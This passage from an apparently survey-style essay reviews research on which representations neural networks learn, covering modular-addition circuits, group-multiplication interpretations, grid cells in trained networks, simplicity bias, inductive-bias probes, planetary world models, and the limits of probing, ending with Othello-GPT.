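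McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the methods as versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to every group.

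They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. If each frequency contributes one cosine to the score, six random frequencies for a modulus of 59 give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.6 with at least 95 per cent probability. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough for a lead of more than 0.9. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

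But one-layer networks without trainable number vectors learned every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their unification also depends partly on leaving out detail. Almost any network whose neurons compute waves at several frequencies fits the template, so fitting it doesn't show how a network combines a and b.

The method researchers use to analyze networks can also make them look more different than they are. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a sparse pattern after reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had missed the circles the network learned because they analyzed the numbers without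 reordering them.

### What the Fourier theorems assume

Fourier analysis breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and weights made of such waves are called Fourier features. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that Fourier features are sufficient for modular addition. If each neuron's input and output weights are waves with suitably matched random phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Proving that a network must have Fourier features requires an assumption beyond the task itself, and three groups of researchers have each used a different one.

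Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, assume the network has the largest possible margin. The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any other answer on any input pair, for a fixed overall size of the weights. In their one-hidden-layer network, each neuron adds a number u for the first input to a number v for the second and squares the result. The square contains the product 2uv, which supplies the multiplication the identities need. They prove that, for a prime modulus p, a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest margin uses every frequency, and each active neuron uses only one.

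A neuron contributes most to the average lead when it uses a single frequency. Each frequency contributes in proportion to the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output, while the size limit applies to the squares of those strengths. Splitting a neuron's weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2 and each product by about 2.8, so the two frequencies together contribute only 71 per cent of what one would have.

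Morwani and colleagues point out that other weights fit every pair without this structure, but with a smaller margin. Nanda and colleagues' network doesn't satisfy the theorem's conclusion either, since it made significant use of only 5 of the 56 frequencies. The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a matching penalty, each neuron had almost exactly one frequency. With ordinary neurons and an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically held about 90 per cent of a neuron's power.

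Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, start from invariance, meaning that some set of changes to the input leaves the output the same. In modular addition, for example, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b doesn't change the answer. They also assume that two sets of weights of the same size can produce the same function only if each neuron's weights differ by a rotation, or by a phase when the weights are complex numbers.

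When the input is a pattern of n numbers arranged in a ring, shifting it by one place has the same effect as shifting the weights one place the other way. If the output doesn't change, the shifted weights can differ from the original ones only by a phase. Each weight is therefore the previous one turned through a fixed angle. Since n steps around the ring must lead back to the first weight, the weights form a wave with a whole number of cycles.

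This theorem doesn't require training or the largest margin, but it does rely on an assumption about how weights determine the function. Marchetti and colleagues show that several kinds of network satisfy the assumption, while conventional deep networks do so only "to an extent".

A proof about what a network represents can start from the training process. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training of networks with small starting weights and neurons that square their input. Random starting weights give each neuron a little of every frequency. The frequencies grow at different rates, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and phase alignment comes to dominate. A network's final frequencies therefore depend largely on its random starting weights. A later paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations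 for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends part of this result from modular addition to any finite group. Both analyses use an idealised form of gradient descent, and the later theorem assumes training on every possible pair.

### Representations or cosets

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Adding fixed numbers modulo 12 gives one group, and reordering five objects gives another. Researchers train networks to take two of the 120 reorderings of five objects and output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

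Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine operations using representation theory. In this branch of mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. For modular addition the matrices can be rotations, which makes the clock a special case. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and gives the highest score to the operation whose matrix matches the product. The representations a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between runs.

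*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same setup for reorderings of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. It found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related operations. For example, one can sort the 120 reorderings of five objects by where they send the object in place 1, which gives five sets of 24. If the first reordering moves an object from place 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then together they move it from place 1 to place 5. This narrows the answer to 24 possibilities without multiplying any matrices. More sets of this kind can narrow it to one.

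The two interpretations are hard to tell apart because the same weights can support both. The answers to "does the object in place 1 go to place 5?" are a constant plus a combination of entries from a single representation with 4 × 4 matrices, so a neuron that computes the answer will look as if it specialises in that representation. The theorems from Morwani and He and their colleagues prove that each neuron uses one representation (or a conjugate pair), but they don't prove that the network multiplies matrices, so they don't settle the dispute.

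### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, proposed a more demanding test of such explanations, which is to use them to prove that the network is accurate. Running the network on every input always provides a proof, but a good explanation should make the proof shorter without making the guaranteed accuracy much lower than the true accuracy.

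Suppose an explanation predicts that the correct answer always scores at least 1 higher than any other answer, and a bound calculated from the weights shows that no score differs from its predicted value by more than 0.3. This proves, without running the network, that the correct answer leads by at least 0.4 on every input. If the best available bound is 0.6, the proof no longer guarantees that the correct answer scores highest, even if the network never makes a mistake. The explanation may have left out something important, or the bound may be too loose.

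Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this test to group multiplication in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Neither of the two earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee of accuracy. By combining elements of both with structure that neither described, they proved that 45 per cent of their networks trained on permutations of five objects were at least 95 per cent accurate. The proofs took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

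Both earlier readings were incomplete, at least for this purpose. Neither the successes nor the failures establish much about networks in general, because each proof covers one set of weights and a network without a useful guarantee may still work in the way the explanation describes. A successful proof doesn't rule out a second explanation that would support an equally good proof.

### What recurrent networks share

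In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of recurrent networks by how their hidden states change over time, as well as by how the states are arranged. The networks had several architectures and learned three tasks from neuroscience.

In one task, a network receives occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and must keep reporting the sign of the latest pulse on each. There are eight combinations of signs, so the network needs at least eight distinguishable states. Trained networks typically had eight stable points, to which the hidden state returned after small disturbances, and pulses moved the hidden state from one point to another. The stable points and the transitions between them were similar across architectures, but the geometry of the hidden states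 differed, and canonical correlation often separated the architectures clearly.

The task requires a network to distinguish eight combinations of signs, but not to store them as stable points. A network whose state circled endlessly could still remember the signs if its output ignored the motion. The shared dynamics are therefore an empirical regularity, though they hold across more network designs than the geometry does.

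In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Ann Huang and colleagues examined what makes solutions vary. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared those with similar performance by their dynamics, their weights, and their behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
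|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Less | More | Mixed |
| Training that changes the hidden features more | Less | More | Mixed |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | Less | Less | Less |

A more complex task can reduce the variety in dynamics because it requires more distinctions and so rules out more solutions. This explanation does not apply to network size, because a larger network can do everything a smaller one can and so has at least as many possible solutions. If the larger network's solutions are still more alike, training must favour some of them more strongly than it does in the smaller network.

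A network's architecture can also change how it solves a task. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes networks that must remember arbitrary sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks learn a separate slot for each item, much like cells in the prefrontal cortex. Networks with an external memory instead learn to track their position in the sequence and store the items outside the recurrent state.

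### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Mammals have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires at many places in a room. These places form a regular pattern of triangles called a hexagonal grid. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. If networks trained on path integration always developed grid cells, that would suggest why brains have them.

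In early work described in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid cell theories, Cueva and Wei trained standard recurrent networks on path integration and found grid-like neurons, though the grids were often square. Ben Sorscher and colleagues then obtained hexagonal grids and explained them in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019). Their networks predicted the activity of simulated place cells rather than outputting a position directly. Each simulated place cell fires near one location and is suppressed in a ring around it.

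In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, this target makes waves of one particular wavelength the most useful, and a requirement that neurons can't have negative activity favours three waves at 60° to each other, which add up to a hexagonal grid. A short calculation suggests this is because the hexagonal grid needs less added activity to stay above zero than a single wave or a square grid does. Relative to its typical (root-mean-square) size, the sum of the three waves never falls below −1.22, while a single wave falls to −1.41 and two waves at right angles, which form a square grid, fall to −2.

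In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks and found that most learned path integration without developing grid cells. Hexagonal grids appeared only with certain kinds of training target, and their spacing depended on the width the modeller chose for the simulated place cells. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) summarises their objection to earlier models, saying that these needed either a hand-crafted, biologically implausible readout or an extra term in the training objective.

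Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which targets would produce grids and which wouldn't. In defending the theory, they also conceded that path integration alone isn't enough to produce them. The networks without grid cells show that a path integrator doesn't need them. Researchers still dispute whether the targets that produce grids resemble anything a brain has to predict, and training more networks on the same targets can't settle that.

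Later work has tried to replace the disputed targets with more general requirements. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations* builds into the recurrent network the requirement that a step of a given length change the hidden state by the same amount wherever the animal is and whichever way it moves. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several groups of grid cells with different spacings, as in brains, without place-cell targets. Their training objectives, among other things, kept the hidden states for different places apart and made the state depend on position rather than route. These models still assume more than path integration, but their assumptions are easier to justify on general grounds.

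Removing one requirement at a time can show which feature of the grid cells depends on it. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer*, requirements for efficient coding alone produce hexagonal grids, but the grids of different cells point in different directions. Adding a requirement for path integration lines them up. Hand-built models update their position by shifting the grid pattern with conjunctive cells, which respond to both the animal's position and its direction of movement. The review notes that nobody has yet reported this mechanism in a trained network.

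## Experiments that measure inductive bias

Most of the networks that learned path integration never developed grid cells, so something besides the task determines whether they appear. Researchers have tried to measure how much the random starting weights, the training algorithm and earlier learning each contribute.

### Simple functions before any training

A simple example is a single unit with seven on/off inputs that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative with probability (½)⁷, or 1 in 128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) ways to assign outputs to them. An assignment picked at random from these would practically never be 0 for every input.

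A single unit can't compute most of those functions, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. But in 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported the same preference in small networks with several layers, which can compute far more of the functions. When they drew the weights at random, functions with short descriptions turned up much more often than complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

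One reason for the bias toward simple functions is that they leave more of a large network's weights free. Suppose each weight and bias term can be −1, 0 or 1, and a network can compute some function without using one of its neurons, which has ten inputs. If that neuron's outgoing weights are all 0, its incoming weights and bias term can take any of 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations without changing the output, whereas a function that needs every neuron leaves no weights free in this way.

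A random continuous weight has zero probability of being exactly 0, so this count no longer works. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) repair the argument by showing that weights close enough to the right ones compute nearly the same function. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling W therefore doubles the number of examples needed for the same bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

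This theorem is about outputs. Its proof counts large networks that contain a small one, but only to show that good solutions fill enough of the space of weights. A network drawn at random need not contain the small one, so the theorem doesn't predict any hidden state.

### Guessing weights instead of training them

If random weights supply most of the bias, gradient descent should find much the same functions as guessing weights at random until a network fits the training data. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training algorithm. They defined a function as a particular list of answers on a test set, and compared how often SGD produces each function with how common that function is among random networks that fit the same training data. If random weights produce one function that fits the data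 with probability 10⁻²⁰ and another with probability 10⁻²⁵, the first is 100,000 times as common among the random networks that fit.

The two measures correlated closely, and a tiny fraction of functions dominated both. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD isn't the main source of inductive bias, though it has smaller effects. However, sampling random weights until they fit thousands of images would take far too long, so for large networks they approximated the second measure.

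In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network happened to classify every training example correctly. This is feasible only with very little data. If random networks labelled images independently, fitting 32 images from two classes would take about four billion guesses. With training sets this small, networks found by guessing classified new images about as accurately as trained ones.

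Later studies complicate this. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) also used small training sets, and found that widening a network improved the results of SGD but not those of guessing, so the benefit came from the training algorithm. Adding layers made both worse to a similar degree. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simpler problem, filling in a matrix from some of its entries, and proved that guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider but better as it gets deeper. The two sets of results are consistent on width but conflict on depth, perhaps because the tasks are so different.

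The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the older view that gradient-based training is itself biased towards solutions that generalise. This view still has good support, including proofs that gradient descent favours large margins or small weights in particular kinds of network. Both sources of bias seem to be real, and their relative importance depends on the network's shape and the amount of data. The guessing experiments also compare only what networks output, not how they compute it.

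### The same picture from different searches

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Drawing the output of each hidden neuron in the same way shows how the network builds the picture.

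One network that Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose favourites, and the program then altered the networks that drew them, occasionally adding neurons and connections. One line of breeding led to a skull, though nobody had set that as the target. The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

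In the bred network, the hidden neurons show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular patches across 12 layers, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture.

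A network that computes 3|x| is a much smaller example of how this can happen. It can take |x| and multiply by 3, or it can add 3 × max(x, 0) and 3 × max(−x, 0). Both methods give the same output for every x. If one weight changes from 3 to 4, the first method computes 4|x|, which is still symmetric. The second becomes steeper on one side than the other, because it stores the two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of solution fractured. They also call it entangled if things that should vary separately, such as hair colour and the leaves in the background, change together.

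Both skull networks have the same architecture and give the same output for every possible input, so the difference between their representations must come from the search procedure, not the task or the architecture. Three pictures are much weaker evidence for the wider hypothesis that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured representations.

Kumar and colleagues raise several of the objections themselves. The two searches differed in many ways at once, including whether human taste guided them, whether the network grew and whether there was a target. The order of discovery probably mattered too, since the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like faces. In an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a set picture. This suggests that having a fixed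 target matters more than using gradient descent. The trained network's features might also be orderly but spread across neurons, though Kumar and colleagues looked at other combinations of neurons and still found disorder.

The most serious difficulty seems to be that a network trained on a single picture has nothing to generalise to. The network saw every pixel during training, so learning a rule about symmetry would not have improved its score. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might well learn such a rule, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this as a future experiment.

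Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 uses separate procedures for adding different things, but a single procedure that received a badly encoded number could fail in the same way. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle the matter, because the skull shows that a fractured network can behave perfectly. Settling it would require examining the model's internals, and a language model's hidden neurons can't be drawn as pictures in this way.

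### What a trained network extrapolates to

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe, a test for learned inductive bias. The test retrains the network on small data sets and examines how the network extrapolates. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read hidden states. The researcher must supply a candidate "world model", which here means only a set of states and a rule that assigns one of them to each input.

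Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a corridor with five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each position 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded the labels it gave other sequences. They did this with 100 random labellings. If the network's bias follows the walker's position, two sequences that end in the same place should get the same label, and sequences that end in different places should often get different ones. They scored each property, with 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one.

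They tested five architectures on the corridor and on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. The pre-trained networks had learned to predict the next move, and at least 99 per cent of their top predictions were legal.

| Network | Corridor: same state treated alike | Corridor: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
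|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

By the Myhill-Nerode argument, a recurrent network such as an LSTM must distinguish the five positions if it always predicts legal moves. But it may also distinguish different routes to the same position, and a score of 0.78 for treating those routes alike suggests that some of these unneeded distinctions affect what it learns next.

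Vafa and colleagues also tested what the networks' inductive bias does follow. In Othello, different boards can allow the same legal moves. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had some pieces wrong but still implied the correct legal moves. The networks therefore seem biased towards distinctions that helped them predict the next step in their original training.

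It is less clear that the scores predict how well a network will learn something useful. Vafa and colleagues trained the same networks on three new questions about the Othello board. Pre-training helped every architecture on all three, and it raised the transformer's accuracy on which colour has more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent. Yet pre-training had left one of the transformer's Othello scores unchanged and lowered the other. Vafa and colleagues report strong correlations between a ratio of the two scores and performance on the new questions, but they leave out the signs. The correlations with accuracy, calculated from their tables, are negative, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse. One recurrent network without pre-training scored a near-perfect 0.99 for telling boards apart, probably because its labels were close to random, and it was among the least accurate on the new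 questions.

### Planets and the law of gravity

In the best-known experiment using this method, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

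They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on a mass and not on distance. Given the predictions of a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

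Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with the transformer's weights frozen and trained a linear probe on its hidden states. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read. Every system in the fine-tuning data had a star of the same mass, and the fine-tuned network kept its information about mass but lost some about speed and distance.

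The probe's layer was chosen using the same 50 test sets, so 0.91 may be slightly too high, but this is far from enough to explain the gap. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network seem to have already represented something it learned only during fine-tuning. In a simulation of exploding stars, a probe recovered almost nothing from a frozen network that predicted badly, yet full fine-tuning of that network reached a correlation of 0.71 because the network learned the answer during fine-tuning.

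The two findings are compatible. Internò and colleagues show that the force could easily be read from the original network, and Vafa and colleagues show that the network didn't use it when they retrained the network in a particular way. A failed extrapolation is therefore poor evidence that information is missing, though it is good evidence about what this kind of retraining produces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how the transformer's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so at first the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered a bin's location from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

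When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to stop errors from building up, the result depended on the transformer's context length.

| Positions the transformer could see | Linear probe for the force (R²) | Linear probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, though the names may overstate the difference. The sun's pull was the same in all their examples, so two exact successive positions essentially determine the whole ellipse, and the current position determines the force. Both networks therefore contain both quantities and differ in which one is easy to read. The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, so no one would have chosen the Newtonian one on accuracy alone.

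None of this transfers directly to general-purpose language models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling these specialised networks foundation models, a term for large models with many uses. Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), supplying ten of the 450 values for each solar system. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

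### Putting a bias in on purpose

Researchers can also give a network a chosen bias and see whether it lasts. Michael Hu and colleagues, in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), trained transformers on artificial languages before training them on English. Languages with nested dependencies, like brackets inside brackets, helped more than other artificial languages. A billion-parameter model that started this way needed a third less training data to reach the same prediction error as one trained only on English, and it generalised better on tests of grammar. A matched amount of extra English helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from more training. Attention heads that formed during training on the artificial language remained important for grammar afterwards.

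McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, chose their bias more precisely by starting from a Bayesian model of language learning. The model's prior is an explicit list of the languages a learner considers likely before seeing any data. A learner with a suitable prior who sees "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb" will guess that strings in the language have equal numbers of a's and b's.

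To transfer the prior, they drew many artificial languages from it. They trained a recurrent network on a few examples from each language, then tested it on new strings from the same language. An outer training loop adjusted the network's starting weights so that the next round of training would work better. The resulting network learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples, much as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn from ordinary English, where it handled recursion and priming (the influence of a recent sentence structure on the next) better than a standard network. The architecture hadn't changed, so the bias lay entirely in the starting weights.

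The network now learns like the Bayesian model, but it may not contain the same prior. Michael Goodale, Salvador Mascarenhas and Yair Lakretz (2025) argue that this kind of training instils reusable mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simple languages. In their experiments, training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000 different ones. Their argument fits the finding about attention heads. If they are right, the bias extends only to tasks where those mechanisms are useful.

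Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly a learned bias constrains the next stage of training. Suppose earlier training leads a learner to treat a nested rule as 1,000 times likelier than a flat one, and each new sentence is twice as likely under the flat rule. After ten sentences, the evidence favours the flat rule by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, so the learner considers the two rules almost equally likely. After 20, it prefers the flat rule by about 1,000 to 1. Enough evidence of this kind would overcome any initial bias unless the learner had given the flat rule a probability of exactly zero.

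Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the biases in these experiments seem to act like priors that enough data can outweigh. The transformers that began by factoring noisy data moved away from the factored form as training went on. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer, its score for telling boards apart was 0.36 with 10 examples and 0.85 with 500. The measured biases therefore describe networks with a particular training history and amount of new data.

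## Probes, interventions and dictionaries applied to one model

It is impractical to train a large language model hundreds of times to see which representations recur, so researchers mostly study a single trained model. They read its hidden states with probes, change them with interventions and decompose them with sparse autoencoders. Each tool relies on an assumption about how the model stores information. If the assumption is wrong, the tool may miss what the model contains or find something that the model never learned.

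### What a successful probe shows

If a probe predicts a quantity accurately, a function of the probe's type can compute that quantity from the hidden states, at least on inputs like those tested. The network may have done the work of extracting the quantity, but the probe may also have learned to compute it, or it may already have been easy to compute from the input.

A linear probe on a hidden state of 768 numbers has 769 adjustable weights, counting the constant. Unless the states have some special arrangement, it can fit any yes/no labels on 769 inputs, and half of all possible labellings of 1,538 inputs. Testing the probe on new inputs catches this kind of memorising, but a part-of-speech probe could also memorise each word's usual part of speech, which would work on new sentences too. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which each word is given a random label and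 the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. If this probe does almost as well as the original, the original's success may come from memorising words.

A probe can also succeed because the information it recovers was already in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, discuss the finding that linear probes can recover the locations of places from a language model's hidden states. Tables of how often words appear near each other already contain rough linear information about location, since "snow" appears near the names of northern cities more often than near those of southern ones. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the model computed any geographic information.

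Their other example is a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and speed. An observer who sees only the position can work out the speed from a few successive readings. Floris Takens proved more generally that 2n + 1 successive readings of almost any single measurement are enough to reconstruct the whole state of a system with n variables. A network that receives such readings has the full state in its input, so finding that state in a hidden layer isn't surprising.

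### Features with little variance

A network can compute a feature reliably even when that feature explains very little of the variance in its hidden state. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that answers two yes/no questions about a list of binary numbers. One answer depends on an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute, and the other on a hard, highly non-linear feature. The network answers both questions perfectly on new inputs, using the same kind of linear step from its last hidden layer. The easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

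For example, the easy feature might set one hidden number to 3 or −3, and the hard feature might set another to 1 or −1. The easy feature then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. But if the readout multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 3, both answers get a score of 3 or −3, and the network's confidence in both answers is the same.

A linear probe would find the hard feature if the researcher knew to look for it, but methods that search for the most prominent features would probably miss it. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions with the most variance, and here the leading directions sort the inputs by the easy feature. Similarity matrices can mislead in the same way, because a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. In some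 cases, networks trained on the same hard features look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier features.

Lampinen and colleagues found two main reasons why simple features take up more variance than hard ones. The first is that networks tend to learn simpler features earlier, and features learned early take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Part of the remaining gap comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on, a network can detect "only a" and "only b", or it can detect "at least one" and "both". The first pair of detectors gives the same output for "neither" and "both", while the second gives the same output for "only a" and "only b", so neither pair can be computed from the other. When a network mixes such versions, the feature's variance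 spreads over more dimensions.

The bias also appears in transformers and convolutional networks, and it generally persists with other optimisers and penalties on large weights. It is an empirical constraint on how networks store features, and a poor guide to what they compute. But researchers can't solve the problem by ignoring variance, because only two of the dimensions in the example affect the answers.

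### Computing with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case of the same gap. A much simplified version works on single digits. To have a remote machine add 4 and 3, you choose two secret digits, say 8 and 9. You add 8 to 4 and 9 to 3 and keep only the last digit of each sum, which gives 2 and 2. The machine adds these and returns 4. You then subtract both secret digits, which gives −13, and add 20 to get back to a single digit. The result is 7, the correct answer.

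The machine has added 4 and 3, but the only numbers it has held are 2, 2 and 4. If the secrets are random, every digit is equally likely to appear in the machine whatever the original numbers were, so no probe on the machine, however powerful, could recover the original numbers. Full schemes also handle multiplication, so they can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications. In many of those schemes the encrypted value determines the original, but nobody knows a practical way to recover it without the key.

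Lampinen and colleagues use the example of homomorphic encryption to argue that a system can compute systematically with features that have no simple format in its states. A probe's failure to find a quantity therefore doesn't prove that the system doesn't use it. It is less clear how much this matters for trained networks. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits push learned systems towards simpler formats. A network that has to give its answer in plain form must also decrypt that answer before the last step.

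### A board inside a sequence predictor

The best-known claim that probing revealed a world model concerns Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In Othello, a player places a piece and flips every opposing piece now trapped in a line between two of the player's own. The network never received a picture of the board, but probes could recover the contents of each square from its hidden states. When the researchers edited those states to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it.

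Linear probes at first did badly at telling black pieces from white, so Li's team used non-linear probes. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if they predict whether a piece belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A piece's colour follows from this label and whose turn it is, but a piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, and no weighted sum can compute that either-or. The early linear probes did badly because they were trained to predict colour, even though the network contained the information needed to work it out.

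In their later paper, Li and colleagues propose general criteria for when a network has a world model. They use the term only for a representation of the world's current state, not of how actions change it. A hidden state contains such a model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps the hidden state to a simple description of the world. Without the limit to simple functions, almost any hidden state would qualify. Further conditions exclude results that follow trivially from the data or the task. Li and colleagues don't test Othello-GPT against these conditions, but it is easy to see how one could.

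A world model counts as *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. In Othello, pieces never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it was occupied at the start or a piece has since been played there. A linear function of the move list can therefore compute which squares are occupied, and a probe that recovered only occupancy would have found nothing the network had to learn. The same function cannot compute the pieces' colours, which depend on all the flips.

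A world model counts as *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output gives the description. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, so the legal moves don't determine the board. The belief about the two-mode machine fails this condition, because a linear formula recovers it from the output.

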